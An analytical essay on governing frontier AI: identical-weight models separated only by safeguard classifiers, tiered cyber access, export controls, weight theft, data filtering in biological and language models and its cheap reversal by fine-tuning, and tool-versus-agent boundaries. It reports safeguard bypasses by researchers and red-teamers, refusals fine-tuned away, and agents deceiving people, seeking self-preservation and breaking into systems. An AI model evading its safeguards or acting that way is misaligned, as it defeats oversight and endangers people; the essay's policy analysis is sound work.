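On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose strength in security comes directly from its strength in programming. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company withheld its best all-round model because it was too good at security, so ordinary programmers could not use it either.

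Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing them, describes the two as configurations of one new model with the same weights. Anthropic's launch post lists the same price for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

The difference is in software that runs alongside the model. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and work on building frontier models. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Outside programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have switched on the same fallback.

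The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

Glasswing members received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity blocks lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones. The company can therefore switch each set of safeguards on or off for each group of customers.

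In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5. The gap between what the two offer is wide in attack work, because Fable 5 requests of this kind fall back to Opus 4.8. The table shows Anthropic's results with safeguards off, and the Opus 4.8 column is roughly the best that a Fable 5 customer can expect.

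| Task | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw and use it to write to the computer's memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Progress towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Write a full working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

The classifiers do little to limit Fable 5 customers who want to reproduce a known flaw, but they greatly limit those who want to write an exploit, which is roughly what a regulator would want. They caught 407 of 410 attempts at the Chrome task, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already done some of the work.

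### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI sells access to its models' cyber abilities at three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a customer who asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. The default GPT-5.5 refuses, and may offer a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has approved the customer for Trusted Access for Cyber, GPT-5.5 writes and documents the exploit. If this customer then asks to run it against a live target, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber does it.

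OpenAI checks the identity of applicants and requires log-ins that resist phishing. It reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group that defends critical infrastructure and accepts closer monitoring.

Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.5-Cyber had some training of its own, mainly to make it more permissive. OpenAI does not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Its weights presumably differ a little from those of GPT-5.5, but the commercial model already had nearly all the attack skill.

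### Versions for governments

Less is public about what the companies supply to governments. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said they refuse less often when working with classified material. The US government was also involved with Mythos 5 from the start. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic deployed the model in collaboration with the government to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

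Anthropic has less control over a government customer than over an ordinary one. When it assessed the risk of its models misbehaving inside major governments, it treated monitoring as only weak protection, because it can see far less at outside organisations than within the company. It also acknowledged that it has limited visibility into how governments use its models. If an agency wanted to use a permissive version of a model for attack, the main restraint would be the agency's own rules.

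### Three weeks in June

A product can change a lot while its weights stay the same, as Fable 5 did in the weeks after its June launch. At first it had a hidden limit on how useful it was for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" and the company reversed the policy within a day or so. Requests about building frontier models now fall back openly to an Opus model.

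On 12 June the US Department of Commerce issued an export control directive, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The directive ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

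The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

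Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only routine work. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique reached only work of that kind. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it says government testers also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

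The government had restricted both versions, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5. Its letter gave no detailed reasons, but treating them alike makes sense if officials thought the two differed only in their safeguards, because a Fable 5 whose safeguards fail completely is at least as dangerous as Mythos 5. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model. Both positions are reasonable, because the government was considering what the weights could do, while Anthropic was considering what its customers could do with them.

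### What a thief would get

If two versions of a model differ only in their safeguards, the danger is in the file of weights. The classifiers are separate programs on the company's computers, so copying the weights doesn't copy the classifiers. The only safeguard that comes with the copy is the refusals from post-training, which a thief can remove.

A stolen model is also much easier to run than to train. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive. Meta trained it on 16,384 chips, but 16 of those chips together have enough memory to run it. Newer models may be larger, but a thief would still avoid nearly all the cost of making them.

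In the June system card, Anthropic (2026) accepts that if a well-resourced state made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, it could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing these attempts. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the intentions of foreign governments, which can change faster than a company can rebuild its security.

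A policy change has the same effect for any ability the company decides to unblock. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a new pair of models with identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Fable 5.1 lets every customer search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards were set to block. Mythos 5.1 also runs Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use the product but cannot give Mythos 5.1 other instructions directly. Both changes help defenders and may well be sensible. But an ability that Anthropic treated as too risky for general sale in June was on general sale by September because the company had changed its policy.

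Open release removes the provider's control altogether. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards at little cost. Users also sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model. Licence terms do not restore that control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

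### How long a restriction lasts

A company that guards its weights perfectly can still lose control of a capability, because other developers may train a similar model and publish it. Anthropic expected this when it withheld Mythos Preview, warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American downloadable model was about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two years earlier, Epoch AI's estimate had been 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

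A lag of six to seven months from 7 April would put downloadable models at the level of Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the Zero Energy network in November, the date would be May or June 2027. These dates are rough. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in attack skills, so it may take longer than usual to match, and a model that equals it on benchmarks may do worse against a real network. Developers may also decide not to publish their strongest models, or governments may stop them.

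Blocking distillation may lengthen the gap by making a leading model harder to copy. Anthropic's other safeguards do nothing to slow a competitor that trains its own model.

A six-month delay is still useful in computer security, because Glasswing members can use it to find and fix flaws. An attacker who later gets a similar model cannot exploit flaws that the victims have already patched. A delay helps less in biology, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take far longer to prepare than a software update.

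### Control by who holds it

The law often treats the same thing differently depending on who has it. A hospital pharmacy can legally hold morphine that a drug dealer can't. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers from its ban on having nuclear weapons. The June directive likewise applied to users according to their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises that AI companies may now need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

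An AI company has better control than a pharmacy in one respect. A hospital takes away the morphine it buys, but a Glasswing member only sends requests to a model that the provider or its cloud partners run. Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 almost at once, which no government can do with uranium it has already exported. Anthropic also keeps a record of all traffic on these models for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks split into many innocent-looking requests.

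The safeguards have held up fairly well in testing. In a public competition, participants spent roughly 1,000 hours making about 100,000 attempts to get past safeguards very similar to those on Fable 5. They succeeded on two specific tasks, but nobody found a universal bypass, one that unlocks most attack work. Participants could not automate their attempts or rewind a conversation after a block, which made the competition harder than a real attack would be.

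The UK's AI Security Institute got further, finding a technique within hours that made the model answer individual questions about attacks. After about two more days, the technique sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but not reliably for a whole task. Anthropic expects the safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That is a serious obstacle for a criminal who may lose the account at any moment, but an intelligence service can spend months trying to break the safeguards.

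Checks on customers can also fail. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch.

### What an inspector could check

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to send requests to the running service and see which ones it blocks. Government testers in Britain and the United States have done this, so the blocking can be measured, but the results apply only to the settings in force on the day of the test.

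Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of safeguard bypasses. It would score how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The scale would help inspectors compare companies' safeguards, but not find an unprotected copy of the weights stored in another building.

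For most lawful users, the line works better than a cap on compute or loss, which would deny them the whole model. A programmer or lawyer can use Fable 5 all day and hardly notice the blocks. The blocks mainly affect security specialists and scientists, since at launch most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

An Anthropic exercise shows what these scientists lose. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken about 72 working days on average. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to establish how large the benefit is, but honest laboratories will clearly want this ability. Anthropic also worries about a well-funded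 weapons programme having it.

Anthropic's response is to approve more people. In April some fifty organisations had access to Mythos Preview. By November any organisation with a beneficial use in security or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each approval serves a lawful need but also creates another account that somebody could steal or misuse.

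A change in safeguards or access can make a model dangerous while leaving very little for outsiders to see. A company can remove a safeguard without using any extra chips, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. By contrast, an inspector can discover that 25 kg of highly enriched uranium is missing from a store. Outsiders can easily see when weights are published, but by then the release can't be reversed.

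How well safeguards work depends on who is trying to get around them. An amateur would have to defeat the classifiers or wait for a downloadable model. The government of a country with a leading AI company may be able to obtain a version with fewer restrictions lawfully, and other powerful states may be able to steal one. Safeguards and access limits are therefore much better suited to stopping terrorists and criminals than to stopping one state from gaining a decisive advantage over another.

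Restricting customers' access also does little about loss of control, because developers themselves use versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic, for example, tests "helpful-only" versions that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in OpenAI's own security test, so no check on customers would have stopped them.

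## Are specialised models and fine-tunes a separate class?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights, so anyone who stole either would have both. Dangerous AI would be easier to restrict separately from commercial models if the dangerous ability required its own weights, which most customers would never use. Biological design models are the most promising candidates for such a separate class. Their developers train them on genes or proteins instead of general text, and the main fear is specifically that somebody could use one to design a more dangerous virus. States could restrict these models without taking anything away from programmers or lawyers.

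### How a biological design model works

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, sort the models by the data they process. Genomic models work on DNA and related sequences, protein models on chains of amino acids, and transcriptomic models on measurements of which genes are active in a cell.

Evo 2 is a genomic model from a team led by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It learns much as a language model does, but it predicts which of DNA's four chemical bases comes next instead of predicting the next word. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the largest version, which has 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other life.

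Evo 2 cannot hold a conversation or explain a laboratory method. Given a stretch of DNA, it can continue the sequence or calculate how probable the sequence is. The probabilities are useful because evolution tends to weed out harmful mutations, so a harmful change usually makes a sequence look less likely. Researchers compare the two versions:

score = ln P(mutated sequence) − ln P(original sequence)

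Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2's probabilities to predict which changes in human DNA cause disease. A mutation that makes the sequence a tenth as probable scores −2.3. A second program built on Evo 2 did very well at classifying variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

They also had Evo 2 write new sequences, including one about as long as a small yeast chromosome. It contained recognisable genes, though fewer than the natural chromosome, and they checked it only by computer. *From prompts to genomes* warns that a sequence can look natural without working as a genome, which also has to copy itself and regulate its genes. But it reports that genome language models have already produced working bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

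Training these models takes little computing by frontier standards. The largest Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula (6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion), which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2 per cent of California's. The 3-billion-weight version of the protein model ESM-2 took about 6 × 10²¹. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

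A model's size is a poor guide to its skill with viruses. On one measure of accuracy at completing short viral genes, *ViroBench* (2026) gives Evo 2 a score of 27.3 with 40 billion weights and 26.9 with 1 billion. The training data for both versions had the same gap, which may be why the extra size helped so little.

### Evo 2 without the dangerous viruses

Brixi and colleagues deliberately excluded from Evo 2's training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants). They then checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses were unrelated to how well the mutated proteins functioned. When the team tried to make it write proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random.

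Leaving some data out of Evo 2's training doesn't hinder a geneticist studying breast cancer. The model therefore resembles the "denatured" reactor fuel of 1946, which its planners hoped would serve peaceful users but be hard to use in bombs. The planners warned that further processing could reverse the denaturing. Brixi and colleagues similarly warned that, because anyone can download Evo 2's weights, additional training might restore what the team left out.

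Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested this by fine-tuning a smaller Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. They then used it to identify mutations that help a different virus, absent from all its training data, escape the immune system. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model and a version fine-tuned on bacteriophages did no better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, so a little of what it learned carried over to a new virus. EVEscape, a tool designed for this one task, scored 0.8.

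Wei and colleagues found that after less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 chip, Evo 2 predicted close relatives of the viruses used in fine-tuning about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. It improved much less on more distant relatives, and in one virus family it did not improve significantly. More worryingly, Evo 2 may have had some of this ability before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the internal activity of Evo 2, without fine-tuning it, and could predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Both sets of predictions were weak, however (a correlation of about 0.16 with laboratory measurements), and they do not consider Evo 2 a real-world threat at present.

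Neither study could show how good Evo 2 would have been if its developers had left viruses in the training data. Testing that requires training the same model with and without them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using ESM-2 models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse on viruses and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

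This separates dangerous from useful ability fairly cleanly, more so than anything in programming, but fine-tuning on the missing viruses removed the separation. Even for the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues needed only 12 to 20 hours on a single H100. The fine-tuning cost $47 to $79 and took less than 0.5% of the computing used in the model's original training. It required only a rented chip and a public database, whereas a country needs an enrichment plant to enrich low-enriched uranium further.

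The cost of recovery did rise with model size, so filtering might protect a much larger model better. Maiwald and colleagues also see some hope in controlling data, because their models learned about a virus family mainly from examples of that family rather than from other families. Withholding new data on the worst pathogens could therefore still help, though it would not affect sequences that scientists have already published.

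### Weapons that are easy to recognise

Armed forces also use AI systems built for one job. Since 2017 the US Defense Department's Project Maven has used image recognition to pick out vehicles and buildings in drone footage. In Ukraine, some drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

An inspector would have a decent chance of recognising these military systems, because they are attached to sensors and weapons and trained on military images. The software alone is harder to classify. A program that keeps a camera drone pointed at a skier has much in common with one that guides a drone into a truck, so an inspector would probably learn more about the drone's purpose from the explosives it carries than from the model's weights.

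Most warnings about advanced AI concern abilities that a targeting model lacks, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, breaking into a power company or escaping its developers' control. Very large numbers of self-guided drones could perhaps cause mass casualties, and states may have good reasons to limit them, but a treaty that did so would not cover frontier models. It would also miss much military use of AI, since armies use general-purpose models for planning and intelligence.

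### OpenAI's attempt to make a dangerous fine-tune

A general-purpose model might also become a distinct and dangerous artifact if fine-tuned for harm. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the model's two sizes, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

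They began by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero and its general ability did not decline. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's best models, and with three downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and lost on the others. It generally did somewhat better than the Chinese models. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 overall. It answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

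In cybersecurity, the training made hardly any difference. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both areas. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI released gpt-oss.

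Most of the gain in biology came from ending the refusals and adding the browser, so the fine-tune largely exposed or supplemented what the model could already do. In cybersecurity, neither change helped much, because the original model had never refused the test tasks and browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model failed because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues describe most of these problems as failures of general ability as an agent. Building a better attacker would therefore have required building a better agent, which commercial developers were already doing for their customers.

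OpenAI was assessing its own product, and some of its choices made gpt-oss look safer while others made it look more dangerous. The training data was small and the supporting software simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. But the Chinese models had no special training, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

The study is also old. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Anthropic calculates it, o3 scores 149 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176, and the best downloadable models are now only months behind the best commercial ones. Fine-tuning made gpt-oss slightly more capable, but it started well below the danger level. The same gain could matter a great deal for a model that starts just below that level. Whether a fine-tune is dangerous therefore depends mostly on the general model underneath, and a regulator who watched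 only for malicious fine-tunes would miss the larger part of the problem.

### Agents that use the specialised tools

General-purpose models could make a separate rule for biological models less useful, either by matching those models or by operating them. Wei and colleagues offer limited evidence on the first possibility. They compared Evo 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model of similar size that was not trained on DNA, by fitting the same kind of statistical model to the internal activity of each. The predictions based on Evo 2 were 53 per cent better for the effects of mutations and 77 per cent better for how deadly a virus would be to mice. Specialised training clearly helps at similar size, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a frontier model can do.

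A frontier model doesn't need to match Evo 2's abilities if it can run Evo 2, whose weights, code and training data are free. Brixi and colleagues combined Evo 2 with two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, to design DNA in which chosen regions would be accessible to the cell's machinery and others closed. Evo 2 can't follow such an instruction directly, so they had it propose many short pieces, used the other two models to predict how accessible each would be, kept the best and repeated the process. With enough computing, they could make the predicted pattern spell "EVO2" in Morse code.

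People wrote the program that connected those models, but companies now sell agents to do that sort of work. Assessing each tool by itself can miss what the tools can do in combination, which Black and colleagues call the "daisy-chain" problem. For example, a restricted chatbot and a filtered design model might each pass a test that they would fail when used together.

In biology, the danger from general-purpose models is more a reasonable expectation than a demonstrated one, because somebody still has to make the organism and find out whether it works. In cybersecurity, general-purpose models have already taken over the Zero Energy network, partly with tools they built themselves, so there was no separate hacking model for a regulator to restrict.

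### *Deep Ignorance* and the missing knowledge

If general models are the main concern, developers could try leaving dangerous material out of their training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with language models of 6.9 billion weights in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It sent any document with at least two of them to a small language model, which classified the content as dangerous biology or ordinary science. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8 per cent of the total.

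O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. When the models could not see a list of possible answers, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. They matched the model trained on unfiltered text on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

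O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles how a trained model processes dangerous subjects.

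But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that somebody who already had the right data could undo the filter for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount is small, but expect getting the data to be the main obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. I find it plausible that data would be the main obstacle for an amateur, but much less so for a government with its own weapons scientists.

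Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could simply read it. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but a weaker one for an agent that can collect and combine hundreds of papers, which a novice could not do alone.

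For a company that keeps its weights private, the same weakness could be an advantage. The company could sell everyone a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and let approved laboratories connect it to a restricted library.

### Finer filters and larger models

Models can learn from very small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

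In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. The model scored about the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which agrees with what Maiwald and colleagues later found for proteins. It is encouraging that a filter could separate medicine from biology, because the two overlap a great deal.

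Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve nothing, apparently because the model can still learn facts that it sees less often. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had the full amount.

Maiwald and colleagues also describe a newer approach that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights to get two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these would be separate files, so a thief who took the public one would not get the other. If the method works at frontier scale, it would come closer than any safeguard now in use to making the dangerous model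 distinct from the commercial one.

### Why this suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. A model, or at least a small one, can't deduce the details of a particular pathogen from reasoning alone. Black and colleagues mention the worry that a sufficiently capable biological model might fill in such gaps from everything else it has learned.

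Hacking depends much less on particular documents. A developer could delete every published exploit, and the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs handle memory and where programmers make mistakes. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and gpt-oss gained almost nothing from 264 hacking puzzles. Both suggest that most of the skill comes from elsewhere in the training. To filter it out, a developer would probably have to remove so much programming material that few customers would want the resulting model.

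### How specialisation meets the four conditions

An inspector with a biological model's weights can measure how well it predicts viral sequences, as Brixi and colleagues did, but this may be the wrong thing to measure. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on influenza, its predictions of the sequences improved sharply, while its usefulness for predicting a strain's deadliness hardly changed. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody has yet established how scores on such tests relate to danger. Inspecting the training data would be more direct, but *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily evaluate datasets that companies or states keep private.

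The case for treating specialised models as a separate class is strongest on lawful demand. Most users of Evo 2 don't need it to handle human viruses, and the scientists who do are far fewer than the world's programmers, so a government could plausibly license them. Those scientists have legitimate work to do, such as designing vaccines. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viruses in which only 0.2 per cent of the training viruses infect people, though a few of those are on an American list of possible bioterrorism agents. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models that were deliberately trained on human pathogens. Its argument that they carry less risk than Evo, because they analyse sequences and do not write them, is reasonable but incomplete. An attacker also needs to know which designs are worth trying, and Black and colleagues partly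 restored a predictive ability in Evo 2.

Specialisation clearly fails the requirement for a visible step. Someone can turn a filtered ESM-2 model into an unfiltered one in a day, on one chip, with public data, and neither power monitoring nor satellite imagery would detect it. The visible steps come later, when somebody orders DNA, equips a laboratory and grows something. Controls on those steps would work whether the design came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook.

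Restricting only specialised models would also miss some of the danger. It would cover part of the biological risk, but a novice who wanted help would be more likely to ask a general-purpose model, which can explain a procedure, than Evo 2, which can only produce sequences. For cyberattacks, there is hardly a specialised class to restrict. OpenAI's closest product is GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is mostly a more permissive version of the model it sells to everyone.

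## Does the ability to act alone mark the boundary?

A state that cannot restrict hacking models as a class could instead try to restrict AI from acting on its own. A chatbot answers a question and waits, while an agent takes a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out. Some researchers have long argued that the serious danger starts with agents. If a model can only answer, nothing happens until a person acts on the answer, so it is hard to see how the model could escape human control. Companies could then sell very capable AI as long as it left the actions to people.

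### Three versions of the argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single rational agent with its own goals. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services. Sotala (2020), in an Alignment Forum entry, repeats a common definition of a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count, even though it would need to know a great deal about the world. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would also count if its task has a fixed end. Drexler offered his idea as a forecast and as design advice. If it were adopted as a rule, it would permit any level of ability and forbid only systems with open-ended goals and no limit on their time or resources.

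Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors want a stricter separation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) they point to experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had specified, such as self-preservation. They propose a system with no goals at all, called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use the theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Researchers could use it directly. It could also act as a guardrail on agents that other people build, by estimating the probability that a proposed action a causes harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a limit ε:

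block a if P(harm | a) > ε

The Scientist AI proposal would allow some agents, but only under the supervision of a non-agentic system. The proposal's weak point is that such a system's answers can still be used to choose actions. For example, a programmer could ask Scientist AI which command would most probably achieve a goal, run the command, report the result and ask again.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes the narrowest boundary. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he separates autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but does one thing, while a chatbot is general and fairly intelligent but acts only when asked. Aguirre objects to systems that are high in all three, which "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". He calls the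 rest Tool AI and wants people to benefit from it. He also wants hard limits on the computing power used to train and run models, so even his plan does not depend on autonomy alone.

These lines would sort real products differently. An agent that spends two weeks rewriting a large program fits Drexler's definition of a service, because the job has a clear end. Bengio would want a guardrail on it. Aguirre would probably forbid it if it ran on a frontier model, depending on the threshold for "high".

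### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known objection predates all three proposals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a ban on agency would not survive competition. Branwen gave two reasons. First, a person who has to approve every action slows the system down and costs money, so a company that removes the person will beat one that doesn't. Second, an agent can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and which tools to use, so it should end up more intelligent than a system that passively receives data.

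Gwern was roughly half right about learning. Frontier models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they passively predict text that people wrote. But reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, accounts for most of o3's lead over GPT-4o.

### What turns a model into an agent

The software that does it can be a few dozen lines long. It sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. With g for the goal, h for the record, a for the model's chosen action and o for what the tool returns, each turn of the loop is:

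a(n) = model(g, h(n)), o(n) = tool(a(n)), h(n+1) = h(n) + a(n) + o(n)

The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost. Running the loop doesn't change the model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers already runs a short version of the loop.

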